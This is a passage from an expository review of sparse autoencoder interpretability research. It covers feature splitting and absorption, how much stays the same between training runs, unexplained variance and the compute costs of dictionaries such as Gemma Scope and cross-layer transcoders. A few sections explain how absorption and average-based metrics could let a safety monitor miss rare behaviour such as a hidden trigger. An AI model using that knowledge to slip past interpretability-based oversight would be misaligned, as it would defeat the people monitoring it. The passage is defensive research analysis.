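When a concept has no latent of its own in a dictionary, it is hard to tell whether a combination of other latents covers it or whether it is absent. Leask and colleagues test for this with a method they call stitching. They add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and now counts it twice.

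Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the team classed a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. They used this rule because such latents usually improved the reconstruction.

One study compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, both trained on GPT-2 small, and classed 657 latents in the larger one as novel. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where it is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rises by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. The novel latents showed a similar pattern on average.

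So at least some of the information really is missing. But these dictionaries are tiny, so the result can't be carried over to one with 34 million latents. Nobody has reported a stitching test on the missing London boroughs, and the coverage test alone can't show which explanation applies to them.

### Do more latents mean more concepts?

A larger dictionary may use its extra latents for concepts that a smaller one already covered. In Anthropic's smallest dictionary, one latent responds to San Francisco. The middle dictionary has two latents in its place and the largest has eleven, each more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting.

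The total number of live latents rose by about the same factor. If this held for every topic, a larger dictionary would describe the same topics in finer detail and add no new ones. But Templeton and colleagues also found earthquake latents with no counterpart among the neighbouring latents of the smallest dictionary when they looked at the two larger ones.

The GPT-2 comparison gives a rough idea of how much new information a larger dictionary adds. Of its 1,536 latents, 657 were novel and the other 879 represented information similar to that in the original 768, so most of the added capacity went to new information. That is encouraging, but common features are the easiest to find, and the proportion could be different when expanding a dictionary that already has most of them.

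Some latents in larger dictionaries combine several latents from a smaller dictionary rather than refining one. A dictionary with a latent for "blue square" can represent a blue square with one active latent, where the smaller dictionary needs two. Training rewards using fewer active latents, even if colour and shape are independent.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each of the 49,152 original latents from about four of 2,304 simpler parts. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

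To check that the parts made sense, the team gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of one latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The 2,304 parts, about one-twentieth the number of latents, accounted for 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. The remaining 45% might be specific knowledge, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, or error in the second SAE. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and recommend trying several for each task.

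### Feature absorption

Splitting still leaves the concept covered. Feature absorption is a more awkward problem, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion".

The "lion" latent and the "starts with L" latent should both be active on "lion". But if the "lion" latent's direction shifts to include some of the "starts with L" direction, the SAE can rebuild the activation with one latent instead of two. Training favours this because it improves sparsity and adds little or no error. The "starts with L" latent then activates on most words that start with L, but not on "lion".

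A person who reads examples where the general latent is active would find nothing wrong with it, because the exceptions never appear in those examples. This could be serious for a safety monitor. For instance, a hypothetical latent that seems to mean "the user is asking about weapons" might fail to activate for the weapons that have their own latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that with both splitting and absorption, an inactive latent does not prove that the information is absent.

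Larger dictionaries make absorption worse, according to benchmark results that Paulo and Belrose cite, and more training data does not reliably reduce it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. The SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the 500-million-token version.

One proposed remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each made up of the first part of the next. For example, it might have dictionaries of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 latents. Each has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the training loss adds up their errors. The smallest dictionary has no "lion" latent, so its "starts with L" latent has to be active on "lion" too. More specific latents can then develop in the later parts without replacing the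 general ones where both apply.

Nesting reduces accuracy somewhat, since the first latents have to work well both alone and as part of the full dictionary. It also doesn't help with rare concepts. The full dictionary still has a limited number of latents, and the frequency rule gives no reason to expect nesting to make them cover rarer concepts.

### Latents spent on one curved feature

A larger dictionary can also spend its extra latents on dividing up a single feature manifold. The model that Michaud and colleagues built gives the number of features, *D*, that a dictionary of *n* latents finds:

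D ∝ n^((1 + b)/(1 + a))

As before, *a* is the exponent for how quickly features become rarer, and *b* is the exponent for how quickly the error on one manifold falls. The formula applies when *b* is smaller than *a*. Otherwise, the number of features found grows in proportion to *n*.

Michaud and colleagues offer guesses at *a* and *b*. They measured *b* at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. They suggest that the scaling laws of language models might be a guide to *a*, which would put it between 0.07 and 0.34, but they call this highly speculative.

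With *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.05, the exponent is 0.78, so finding 83 times as many features would take about 280 times as many latents. With *a* = 0.07, the exponent is 0.98, and the number of latents needed would grow almost in proportion to the number of features. Both results are calculations from their formula.

The penalty may never arise if real features vary in strength. When features varied this way, the SAEs soon stopped dividing a shape among more latents, and the error levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A feature shaped like a thick ring in two dimensions would therefore need only four latents, however large the dictionary.

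Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Latents that divide up one small surface should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, and few latents did. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one the team examined closely, those neighbours were dead. This is decent evidence against heavy crowding on simple curves. It is weaker evidence against crowding on surfaces with many dimensions, where thousands of latents can spread out without coming so close together.

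### Different training runs find different latents

If an SAE discovered a fixed list of features, training it twice should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, tested this by training two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching procedure, to pair each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

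For Pythia 160M, a small model, dictionaries with 32,000 latents each shared 42% of them. For Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, dictionaries with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Older ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap with smaller ReLU dictionaries.

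The team then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, bringing the total to nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Across all nine, that works out to at least 100,000 latents that appeared only once, more than three times as many as one dictionary holds.

One explanation is that the target model has many more features than one dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different sample. Some of the unmatched latents do have clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other run responds to fragments of words. If this explanation is right, counting the features found in a single run would seriously underestimate how many the model has.

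The other explanation is that the runs divide up the same information differently, as two maps might divide the same city into different districts. In support, Ghosh and colleagues cite later research which found that latents that change from run to run contribute little to the reconstruction and, as a group, occupy similar regions of the activation space in every run. If this explanation is right, combining nine dictionaries would add many entries but little knowledge. The Supreme Court latent suggests that both explanations are partly true.

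Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of text and compared each with a version trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents matched closely with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million, even though the reconstruction at 50 million was already close to the larger run's. A team that stops training when the error levels off may therefore save a lot of computing but end up with latents that another run would not reproduce. The 1,500-fold estimate above depends on such a stopping rule, so it is probably too low for anyone who needs individual latents to be reliable.

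Learning the same dictionary every time would not fully solve the problem. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well, yet activate different latents on the same input. For example, three latents might point right (1, 0), up (0, 1) and diagonally (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) equals right plus up, or 1.41 times the diagonal. Both combinations have zero error, but an analyst would interpret them differently.

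To prevent this, the directions that are active together must be sufficiently distinct. Nelson and colleagues express the condition as

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where *D* is the dictionary, *z* is the list of latent strengths and δ is a small number. In words, a reconstruction should have about the same length as the list of strengths that produced it. If right and diagonal are both active with strength 1, the squared lengths are 2 and 3.4, so the condition fails for any δ below about 0.7. Checking every possible combination in a large dictionary is hopeless, and the team checks only those that occur in the data.

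Their modified design, the identifiable SAE, had lower error and was more stable between runs than a standard TopK SAE. It also lets a latent have a negative strength. Latents in ordinary SAEs can't go below zero, so these SAEs often learn two latents that point in opposite directions. One signed latent can replace such a pair, which would halve the number of entries in a dictionary made up entirely of opposite pairs.

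## How much of the model's activity stays unexplained?

How much of the model's activity stays unexplained depends on how researchers measure it. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the activations at one layer replaced by reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary. The altered model scored 98.2% on one common scale, where 100% means undamaged predictions. By another measure, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing.

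### Three measures of completeness

The simplest measure is the share of variance explained, which is 100% minus the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65% for each of their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average, so up to 35% of the variance at the layer they studied was unexplained. For a converged GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents, the scaling law in the earlier section gives about 70% of variance explained at *k* = 32 and 77% at *k* = 128.

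Variance explained counts every direction in the activations, including any that the later layers ignore. To see what the missing part does to the model's predictions, researchers put the reconstruction back into the target model and let the remaining layers run on it. They then compare the prediction loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The usual score compares the damage with what happens if they set the activations to zero:

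loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_SAE) / (L_deleted − L_original)

OpenAI has not published the underlying losses for GPT-4, but invented values that fit both of its figures show how the scale works.

| Activations at the chosen layer | Prediction loss (invented) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.50 | 100% |
| Reconstructed | 1.68 | 98.2% |
| Set to zero | 11.70 | 0% |

Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed. The resulting loss of 11.70 is slightly worse than the 11.5 from picking at random among 100,000 tokens, so almost anything looks good by comparison. For example, a program that used only how common each word is would score 46% if its loss were 7, a number invented for illustration.

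Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much computing it would take to train a language model to the same loss. Loss falls very slowly as training computing grows. If it falls as C^(−0.05), where C is the training computing and the exponent is another invented but plausible value, ten times the computing lowers it by only 11%. Reaching a loss of 1.68 would then take only about a tenth of the computing needed to reach 1.50, although the difference is less than 2% of the distance to the zero baseline.

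The 10% figure is the more informative of the two, but models with the same average loss can have different abilities, and a large model with one damaged layer may fail differently from a small one. The figure also covers only one layer. Explaining the whole computation would require replacing the activations at many layers, and the errors could build up.

Explained variance and prediction loss can lead to different conclusions about how much remains unexplained. At one layer of GPT-2 small, with sparsity fixed, Gao and colleagues found that the two were related by a power law as the dictionary grew. That relationship did not hold across layers. In the last two layers, reconstruction error fell, but substituting the reconstructions harmed prediction more than it did earlier in the network. Reconstruction error is therefore useful for comparing dictionary sizes at one layer, but not for judging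 which layers are best explained.

### When one direction dominates the variance

Variance explained can greatly overstate how well an SAE reconstructs a model's activations when a few of them are enormous. Many language models produce massive activations, extreme values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models these values caused 70% to 99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction. An SAE learns to reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so it scores highly even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

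If the main direction holds a share *w* of the variance, the total error is

error = w × (error along the main direction) + (1 − w) × (error in everything else)

In Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variance outside the main direction, 1 − *w*, is about 0.11%. The SAEs left 33% of this share unexplained, but that is only 0.04% of the total variance, so the reported score was 99.96%. Across the models tested, standard SAEs left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

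Those dictionaries had only four latents per dimension of the residual stream and were trained on 5 million tokens, so larger ones would presumably do better. The distortion also occurs in released dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, Google's later public collection, the error outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the reported error.

How much massive activations affect the company figures depends on how each team prepared its data. OpenAI rescaled every activation to the same length, which removes most of the extra weight of the huge ones. Anthropic multiplied all activations by one common factor, which leaves the huge ones as dominant as before. If Claude 3 Sonnet has massive activations, the 65% figure may overstate how much of its activity is explained, though Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to check.

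Massive activations also affect which latents seem important. An SAE can rebuild the main direction from several latents that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. If one of these latents is removed, the other components no longer cancel and the model's predictions get worse. The latent therefore looks important, even though another training run will use a different set. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most harm had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

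To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the main direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run without this change, and between 73% and 99.5% did with it. The error outside the main direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. Most of this error is therefore real and needs another explanation.

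### What the remainder may contain

Part of the unexplained activity surely comes from rare features that have no latent yet, like the missing London boroughs, and part may be curved structure of the kind Zaher and colleagues studied. Some of the rest may be meaningless noise, which an analyst could safely ignore if there were a way to recognise it.

The SAE also introduces errors that don't come from the target model. It may activate the wrong latent, miss a weak feature that falls below its threshold, or give a latent the wrong strength. Even Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, although its SAEs are designed to avoid this shrinkage. Better training should reduce these errors.

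### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these possibilities. They write the error as a sum:

x − x̂ = missing features + dense structure + introduced error

Dense structure covers noise and anything else a few directions can't represent. Nobody can observe the three terms separately, so the team looked for a test that they would affect differently. They fitted a matrix *B* that predicts the error from the original activation. The part it predicts, *Bx*, is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

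An invented example shows why this might work. An activation has three features at right angles, with strengths 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the dictionary has latents only for the first two. The error is (0, 0, 0.3). A matrix that keeps the third coordinate and deletes the others predicts the error perfectly for every activation. But if the first latent has a threshold of 0.5, its error is zero when the first feature has strength 0.8, and 0.4 when the feature has strength 0.4, because the latent stays off. No matrix can turn 0.8 into 0 and 0.4 into 0.4, so this error falls in the nonlinear part.

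The team used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because those tokens are easier to reconstruct. The matrix typically predicted about half of the variation in the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with a linear formula accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation.

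The linear part of the unexplained activity shrank as dictionaries grew. With the number of active latents fixed, the nonlinear part remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance in the middle layer examined in each Gemma model. It seemed to fall somewhat with dictionary size at other layers, but those had few dictionaries to compare. If the share stays constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grow further, extra latents will never remove the nonlinear part there, and it would account for much of the fitted floor in the scaling law. Allowing more latents to be active did reduce it.

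Larger dictionaries failed on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by one constant gave a good prediction of a large dictionary's error. A team could therefore save money by training a small dictionary first to find out which text a large one would reconstruct badly.

#### Is the nonlinear part really different?

To check, the team trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one 16,000-latent dictionary, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable in a test where a language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict where the latent would activate. These differences are in the expected direction but modest, and the nonlinear error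 clearly contains some structure that an SAE can learn.

The nonlinear part of the error also affects the target model's predictions. Adding one part of the error back to the reconstruction improved prediction loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part. If the nonlinear part were noise that later layers ignore, restoring it should have made no difference.

Earlier work found that SAE errors damage predictions more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that the errors are unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which the gap disappeared when researchers instead compared SAE errors with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Language models seem to tolerate purely random changes well, so the first comparison probably made SAE errors look worse than they are.

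Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part is mostly error that the SAE introduces. To test the method, they used SAE reconstructions, in which they knew every feature, in place of real activations and added two kinds of artificial noise. Their estimate of dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the SAE's output. These results support the method well, but it failed on activations built from random directions, and the nonlinear part may include some dense structure.

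One attempt to reduce the error kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents on each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, which also casts some doubt on the suspicion that the SAE introduces that part. If it does, the problem seems to lie more in the directions it has learned than in how it picks among them.

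*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same split to SAEs trained only on clinical text, again for Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. One would expect this if the linear part of the error consists largely of features the general-purpose dictionaries had no room for.

### Why a low average does not rule out a rare danger

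All three measures of completeness are averages over ordinary text, and the behaviour that worries safety researchers may hardly ever occur in it. If a feature is active on a share *p* of tokens, then

average error = p × (error on those tokens) + (1 − p) × (error on all others)

The error on the rare tokens can therefore be as large as the average error divided by *p*.

Suppose a hidden trigger is active on one token in 100 million. By the frequency rule in the previous section, even Anthropic's largest dictionary probably has no latent for something that rare. Suppose also that all activations have the same length, that the trigger makes up 20% of the squared length when it is active, and that the reconstruction loses it completely. The average error then rises by

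0.2 × 0.00000001 = 0.000000002

which is 0.0000002 percentage points. If losing the trigger raises the prediction loss on those tokens by 5, the 98.2% in the table falls by about 0.0000005 percentage points. Nobody would notice either change, yet a service that processes a trillion tokens would meet the trigger 10,000 times.

To guarantee from the average alone that the error on those tokens is below 10%, a team would need an average error below one part in a billion. Current dictionaries leave 20% to 35%. (All of these figures are calculations from the invented case.)

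The unexplained remainder can still be inspected. Attribution graphs, for instance, include it as error nodes, although an analyst can't interpret them. A monitor could also flag any token whose error is much larger than the linear formula predicts. Engels and colleagues did not test this use, and a monitor looking for one token in 100 million would need an extremely low false-alarm rate.

### Training on the model's own predictions

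Some of the missing variance may not affect the target model's behavior. Suppose an SAE makes an error of 0.2 along a direction that has no effect on later layers and an error of 0.1 along one that does. The first error is four times as large when squared, so ordinary training puts more weight on reducing it. End-to-end training reduces the second error instead.

The method runs the target model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the reconstruction in place of the activation. It then adjusts the SAE to bring the two sets of predictions together. In the version that *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives, the loss is

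loss = KL(ŷ, y)

where *y* is the original model's probabilities for the next token, ŷ is the probabilities after the substitution, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. It is zero when they are identical.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) explains why few teams use end-to-end training for a whole run. Each step needs a second run through the model and a backward pass to compute the corrections, which together multiply the computing per step by about four. Ordinary training can also stop the target model at the layer of interest and reuse the recorded activations for several SAEs. Without these two savings, training six SAEs at a middle layer can take as much as 48 times the computing for activations. An SAE trained only on predictions may also reconstruct the activations poorly and describe a computation that the model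 did not perform, because different activations can lead to the same prediction.

Karvonen trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added a prediction term, weighted equally with reconstruction error, only for the last 25 million tokens. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this removed 20% to 50% of the extra prediction loss that the reconstructions caused. This method matched or beat full end-to-end training at most sparsity levels and took about half the time, but did worse when only 20 latents were active.

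In the invented GPT-4 example, a reduction of this size would raise the loss recovered from 98.2% to between 98.6% and 99.1%, and the equivalent training compute from 10% to between 15% and 30%. That would be a large gain for so little extra training, but Karvonen did not test whether it carries over to a model of that size.

Prediction loss can fall without the latents getting better. Karvonen found that several quite different adjustments gave similar gains and that combining them added little. Even an adjustment restricted to two directions captured more than half of the benefit. Ordinary SAEs seem to share one simple, easily corrected error, and correcting it may not reveal any new features. On SAEBench, which tests how useful the latents are, some scores improved and others fell.

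End-to-end training also averages its loss over tokens, so it has the same weakness with rare behaviour. The trigger that occurs once in 100 million tokens would most likely not appear in Karvonen's 25 million.

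## How much computing does it take to build dictionaries for a whole model?

According to the few published figures, building a set of dictionaries that covers every layer takes between about 1% and 13% of the computing used to train the target model, but those dictionaries are small. Covering every layer with dictionaries as large as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic trained on single layers could take more computing than training the model itself.

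Researchers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to compute the corrections to the parameters. This holds for SAEs as well as language models.

### Gemma Scope

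*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of SAEs that covers every layer of two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The team trained SAEs at three places in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The models have 26 and 42 layers, which makes 204 places in total. The team also trained extra dictionary sizes at some of these places and a few SAEs for a 27-billion-parameter model, for a total of more than 400 SAEs. Most come in several levels of sparsity, so the release contains over 2,000 sets of weights.

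Google's work took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so by the rule of thumb Google used at least 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 3 × 10^19 for each released SAE.

One SAE of this kind takes little computing to train. On eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,000 latents processes a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, which works out to about a day for 8 billion tokens. The total is large because the team repeated the training for each place in the model, dictionary size and level of sparsity.

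Storage was an unexpectedly large engineering problem. An activation vector from the 9B model has 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, so 8 billion vectors fill about 100 tebibytes. The activations from all 204 places take up about 17 pebibytes (a pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes), and the whole project stored about 20. Lieberum and colleagues kept the activations because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the target model again to regenerate them. Reading them back quickly enough was also difficult, because each training job processes about 59 megabytes every 45 milliseconds and so needs more than a gigabyte per second from disk. The team built shared servers that read each stretch of data once and passed it to several training jobs.

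### Gemma Scope 2

Google's second collection covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at the same three places in every layer, as well as transcoders for every layer. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream SAEs with 1 million latents. Google's December 2025 announcement put the stored data at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as for the first collection, and the trained parameters at over 1 trillion.

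Those figures don't give the dictionaries' computing as a share of the computing used to train the target models. Google trained the 27B model on 14 trillion tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which works out at about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But McDougall and colleagues do not state in their account of the training how many tokens they used for the dictionaries.

### Why cross-layer transcoders cost more

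An SAE or an ordinary transcoder has one encoder and one decoder. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the latents at each layer need a separate decoder for every layer they write to. In a three-layer model, the first layer's latents write to three layers, the second's to two and the third's to one, which makes six decoders instead of three. With *L* layers the number is

L(L + 1) / 2

There are 351 decoders for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 903 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. If every layer keeps the same number of latents, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. The amount of computing does too, unless the program skips the inactive latents.

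CLTs compare better if the total number of latents is fixed instead. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT then has the same number of encoder parameters as a set of single-layer transcoders and about *L*/2 times as many decoder parameters. It also needs fewer latents to reach a given level of performance. When they trained both designs with the same amount of computing, the CLT did better on some measures and about as well on others. Its better performance per latent therefore seems to make up for the extra computing each latent needs, at least at the sizes they tested.

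CLTs also put more load on the network between chips. In Anthropic's setup, each chip holds some of the latents and computes their contribution to the reconstruction, and the chips then add these contributions together. For a CLT they do this for every layer's output, so each chip exchanges *L* times as much data as it would for single-layer transcoders, though it does the same amount of arithmetic.

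#### Skipping the inactive latents

A dictionary of 100,000 latents might have 100 active on a given token. An ordinary matrix multiplication still processes the other 99,900, even though they are zero and add nothing to the result. Sparse kernels are low-level routines that process only the active latents. Gao and colleagues wrote them for TopK SAEs, and Google used a variant for its CLTs. McDougall and colleagues report that the variant made the effective computing grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

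Sparse kernels can save only a limited amount of computing when training an ordinary SAE. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides a training step into six main computations, and sparse kernels speed up five of them. The sixth is the encoder's first pass, which has to score every latent to find which ones are active. The six are about equal, so the total can fall to one-sixth at best (by calculation). Sparse kernels can save more for a CLT because most of its parameters are in the decoders. Ameisen and colleagues, who had not implemented sparse kernels, estimate a possible reduction of up to *L*/2, or 13-fold for Gemma 2 2B and 21-fold for 9B. They expect the network to become the bottleneck after that.

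Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, which still grows with the square of the number of layers. The parameters have to fit in memory, so Google spread the decoder weights over many chips.

#### Starting from single-layer dictionaries

Google also shortened CLT training by starting from dictionaries it had already trained one layer at a time. Simply joining them gave poor results because the same concept often had a latent in several layers, but McDougall and colleagues fixed this problem.

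1. Begin with the earliest layer and take the first part of its dictionary. These are Matryoshka SAEs, so the most general latents come first.
2. For each latent taken, find the most similar latent in each later layer and cross it off.
3. Move to the next layer and choose from the latents that remain.
4. Train the combined dictionary, at first with many active latents per token, and reduce the number to the target over 50,000 steps.

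McDougall and colleagues used directions from single-layer dictionaries to start training a crosscoder, a related design that reconstructs several layers at once. The crosscoder's latents stayed fairly close to those directions, so the single-layer dictionaries had already captured much of what it learned. They say that starting this way reduces training time, but they do not give a figure.

Even with both savings, Google released CLTs only for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, with at most about 512,000 latents. For the larger models, it released crosscoders that cover four layers each.

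### Interpretation computing as a share of training computing

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computing needed to train CLTs for two Gemma 2 models without sparse kernels. A CLT with 2 million latents for the 2B model, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its theoretical speed. A CLT with 5 million latents for the 9B model, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 3,844 hours on the same chip. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the first would cost about $600 and the second about $11,500.

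The rule of thumb nearly reproduces both estimates. A CLT with *n* latents in total and a stream of width *d* has about

n × d × (1 + L/2)

parameters, where the 1 stands for the encoder and *L*/2 for the average number of decoders per latent. For the 2B model this gives

2,000,000 × 2,304 × 14 ≈ 65 billion parameters

6 × 65 billion × 1 billion tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP

The targets' own training computing can be calculated from the parameter and token counts in Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024).

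| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Target's parameters | 2.6 billion | 9.2 billion |
| Target's training tokens | 2 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Target's training FLOP | 3.1 × 10^22 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| CLT's parameters | 65 billion | 394 billion |
| CLT's training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| CLT's training FLOP | 3.8 × 10^20 | 6.9 × 10^21 |
| CLT's share of target's training FLOP | 1.2% | 1.6% |

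(The targets' FLOP, the CLTs' parameters and the shares are calculations. The other figures are published.)

The CLTs are about 25 times as large as the 2B model they explain and about 43 times as large as the 9B model. Training them takes so little compute only because it uses at most one token for every 2,000 used to train the target model.

On the same basis, the first Gemma Scope took at least 13% of the computing used to train the 2B and 9B models together. This is a more realistic guide to how much computing a research collection needs than Anthropic's estimates, which cover one run each, because the Gemma Scope team trained many versions of each dictionary.

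The denominators are probably too low. Google trained both target models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's predictions, and the rule of thumb omits the larger model's computing. If the larger model was the 27B model in both cases, including its computing would reduce the share from 1.6% to 0.8% for the 9B model and from 1.2% to about 0.3% for the 2B model.

#### Why the share is not a price for understanding

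A more important limitation is that the numbers of latents and tokens were chosen without requiring the CLT to explain a given part of the target's behaviour. Anthropic used up to 30 million latents and about 16 billion tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The same settings on Gemma 2 2B would mean 15 times as many latents and 16 times as many tokens. This would increase the computing 240-fold to 9 × 10^22 FLOP and raise the share from 1.2% to nearly 300%.

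It isn't clear how much quality these amounts buy. For an 18-layer research model, Anthropic's largest CLT had 10 million latents. When it took the place of the model's MLPs, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's for only 50% of the test prompts. (The team had left out prompts that the model got wrong or found very easy.)

Similar arithmetic applies to ordinary SAEs. Suppose a team wanted a residual-stream dictionary at each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

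| Latents per layer | Tokens | Total FLOP | Share of target's training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Gemma Scope's largest) | 16 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 7% |
| 16 million (OpenAI's largest for GPT-4) | 40 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 270% |

These totals are calculations for one dictionary per layer, without sparse kernels. Perfect sparse kernels would cut the second share to about 45%. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding a complete set of features would take more computing than training the target model. That looks plausible for a 9-billion-parameter model too, because even 16 million latents per layer would probably leave out many rare concepts.

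The share could also change with the size of the target. If the number of latents per layer grows in proportion to the width d of the residual stream, a CLT's parameters grow as d²L², where L is the number of layers, while the target's grow as d²L. Doubling the depth would then double the size of the CLT relative to the target. Whether its share of the computing also doubles depends on how many tokens each trains on.

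### Splitting the dictionary among experts

With sparse kernels, most of the remaining work is scoring every latent in the encoder. Mudide and colleagues reduce this work with the Switch SAE, a version of the mixture of experts that Templeton and colleagues had suggested. It splits the dictionary into many small SAEs, called experts. For each activation, a small network called a router gives every expert a probability, and only the most probable expert runs. With 64 experts and a dictionary of 1 million latents, the encoder would score only about 16,000 latents per token.

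To make this trainable, the program multiplies the chosen expert's output by the probability the router assigned to it, so the reconstruction error also trains the router. A second term in the loss favors an even split of activations among the experts, since otherwise some would receive few or none and others too many.

On one layer of GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the computing. Their training used about 820 million tokens and 32 active latents.

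The drawback of Switch SAEs is that they use latents less efficiently. At the same total number of latents, they had higher error than TopK SAEs, though they mostly beat the older ReLU design. One reason is that experts can't share latents, so a feature that appears in several kinds of text may need a copy in each expert. Between 5% and 10% of the latents in Switch SAEs had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with almost none in TopK SAEs. Each duplicate takes up memory and has to be labeled separately. The gap in error narrowed as the dictionaries grew, which is encouraging for large runs.

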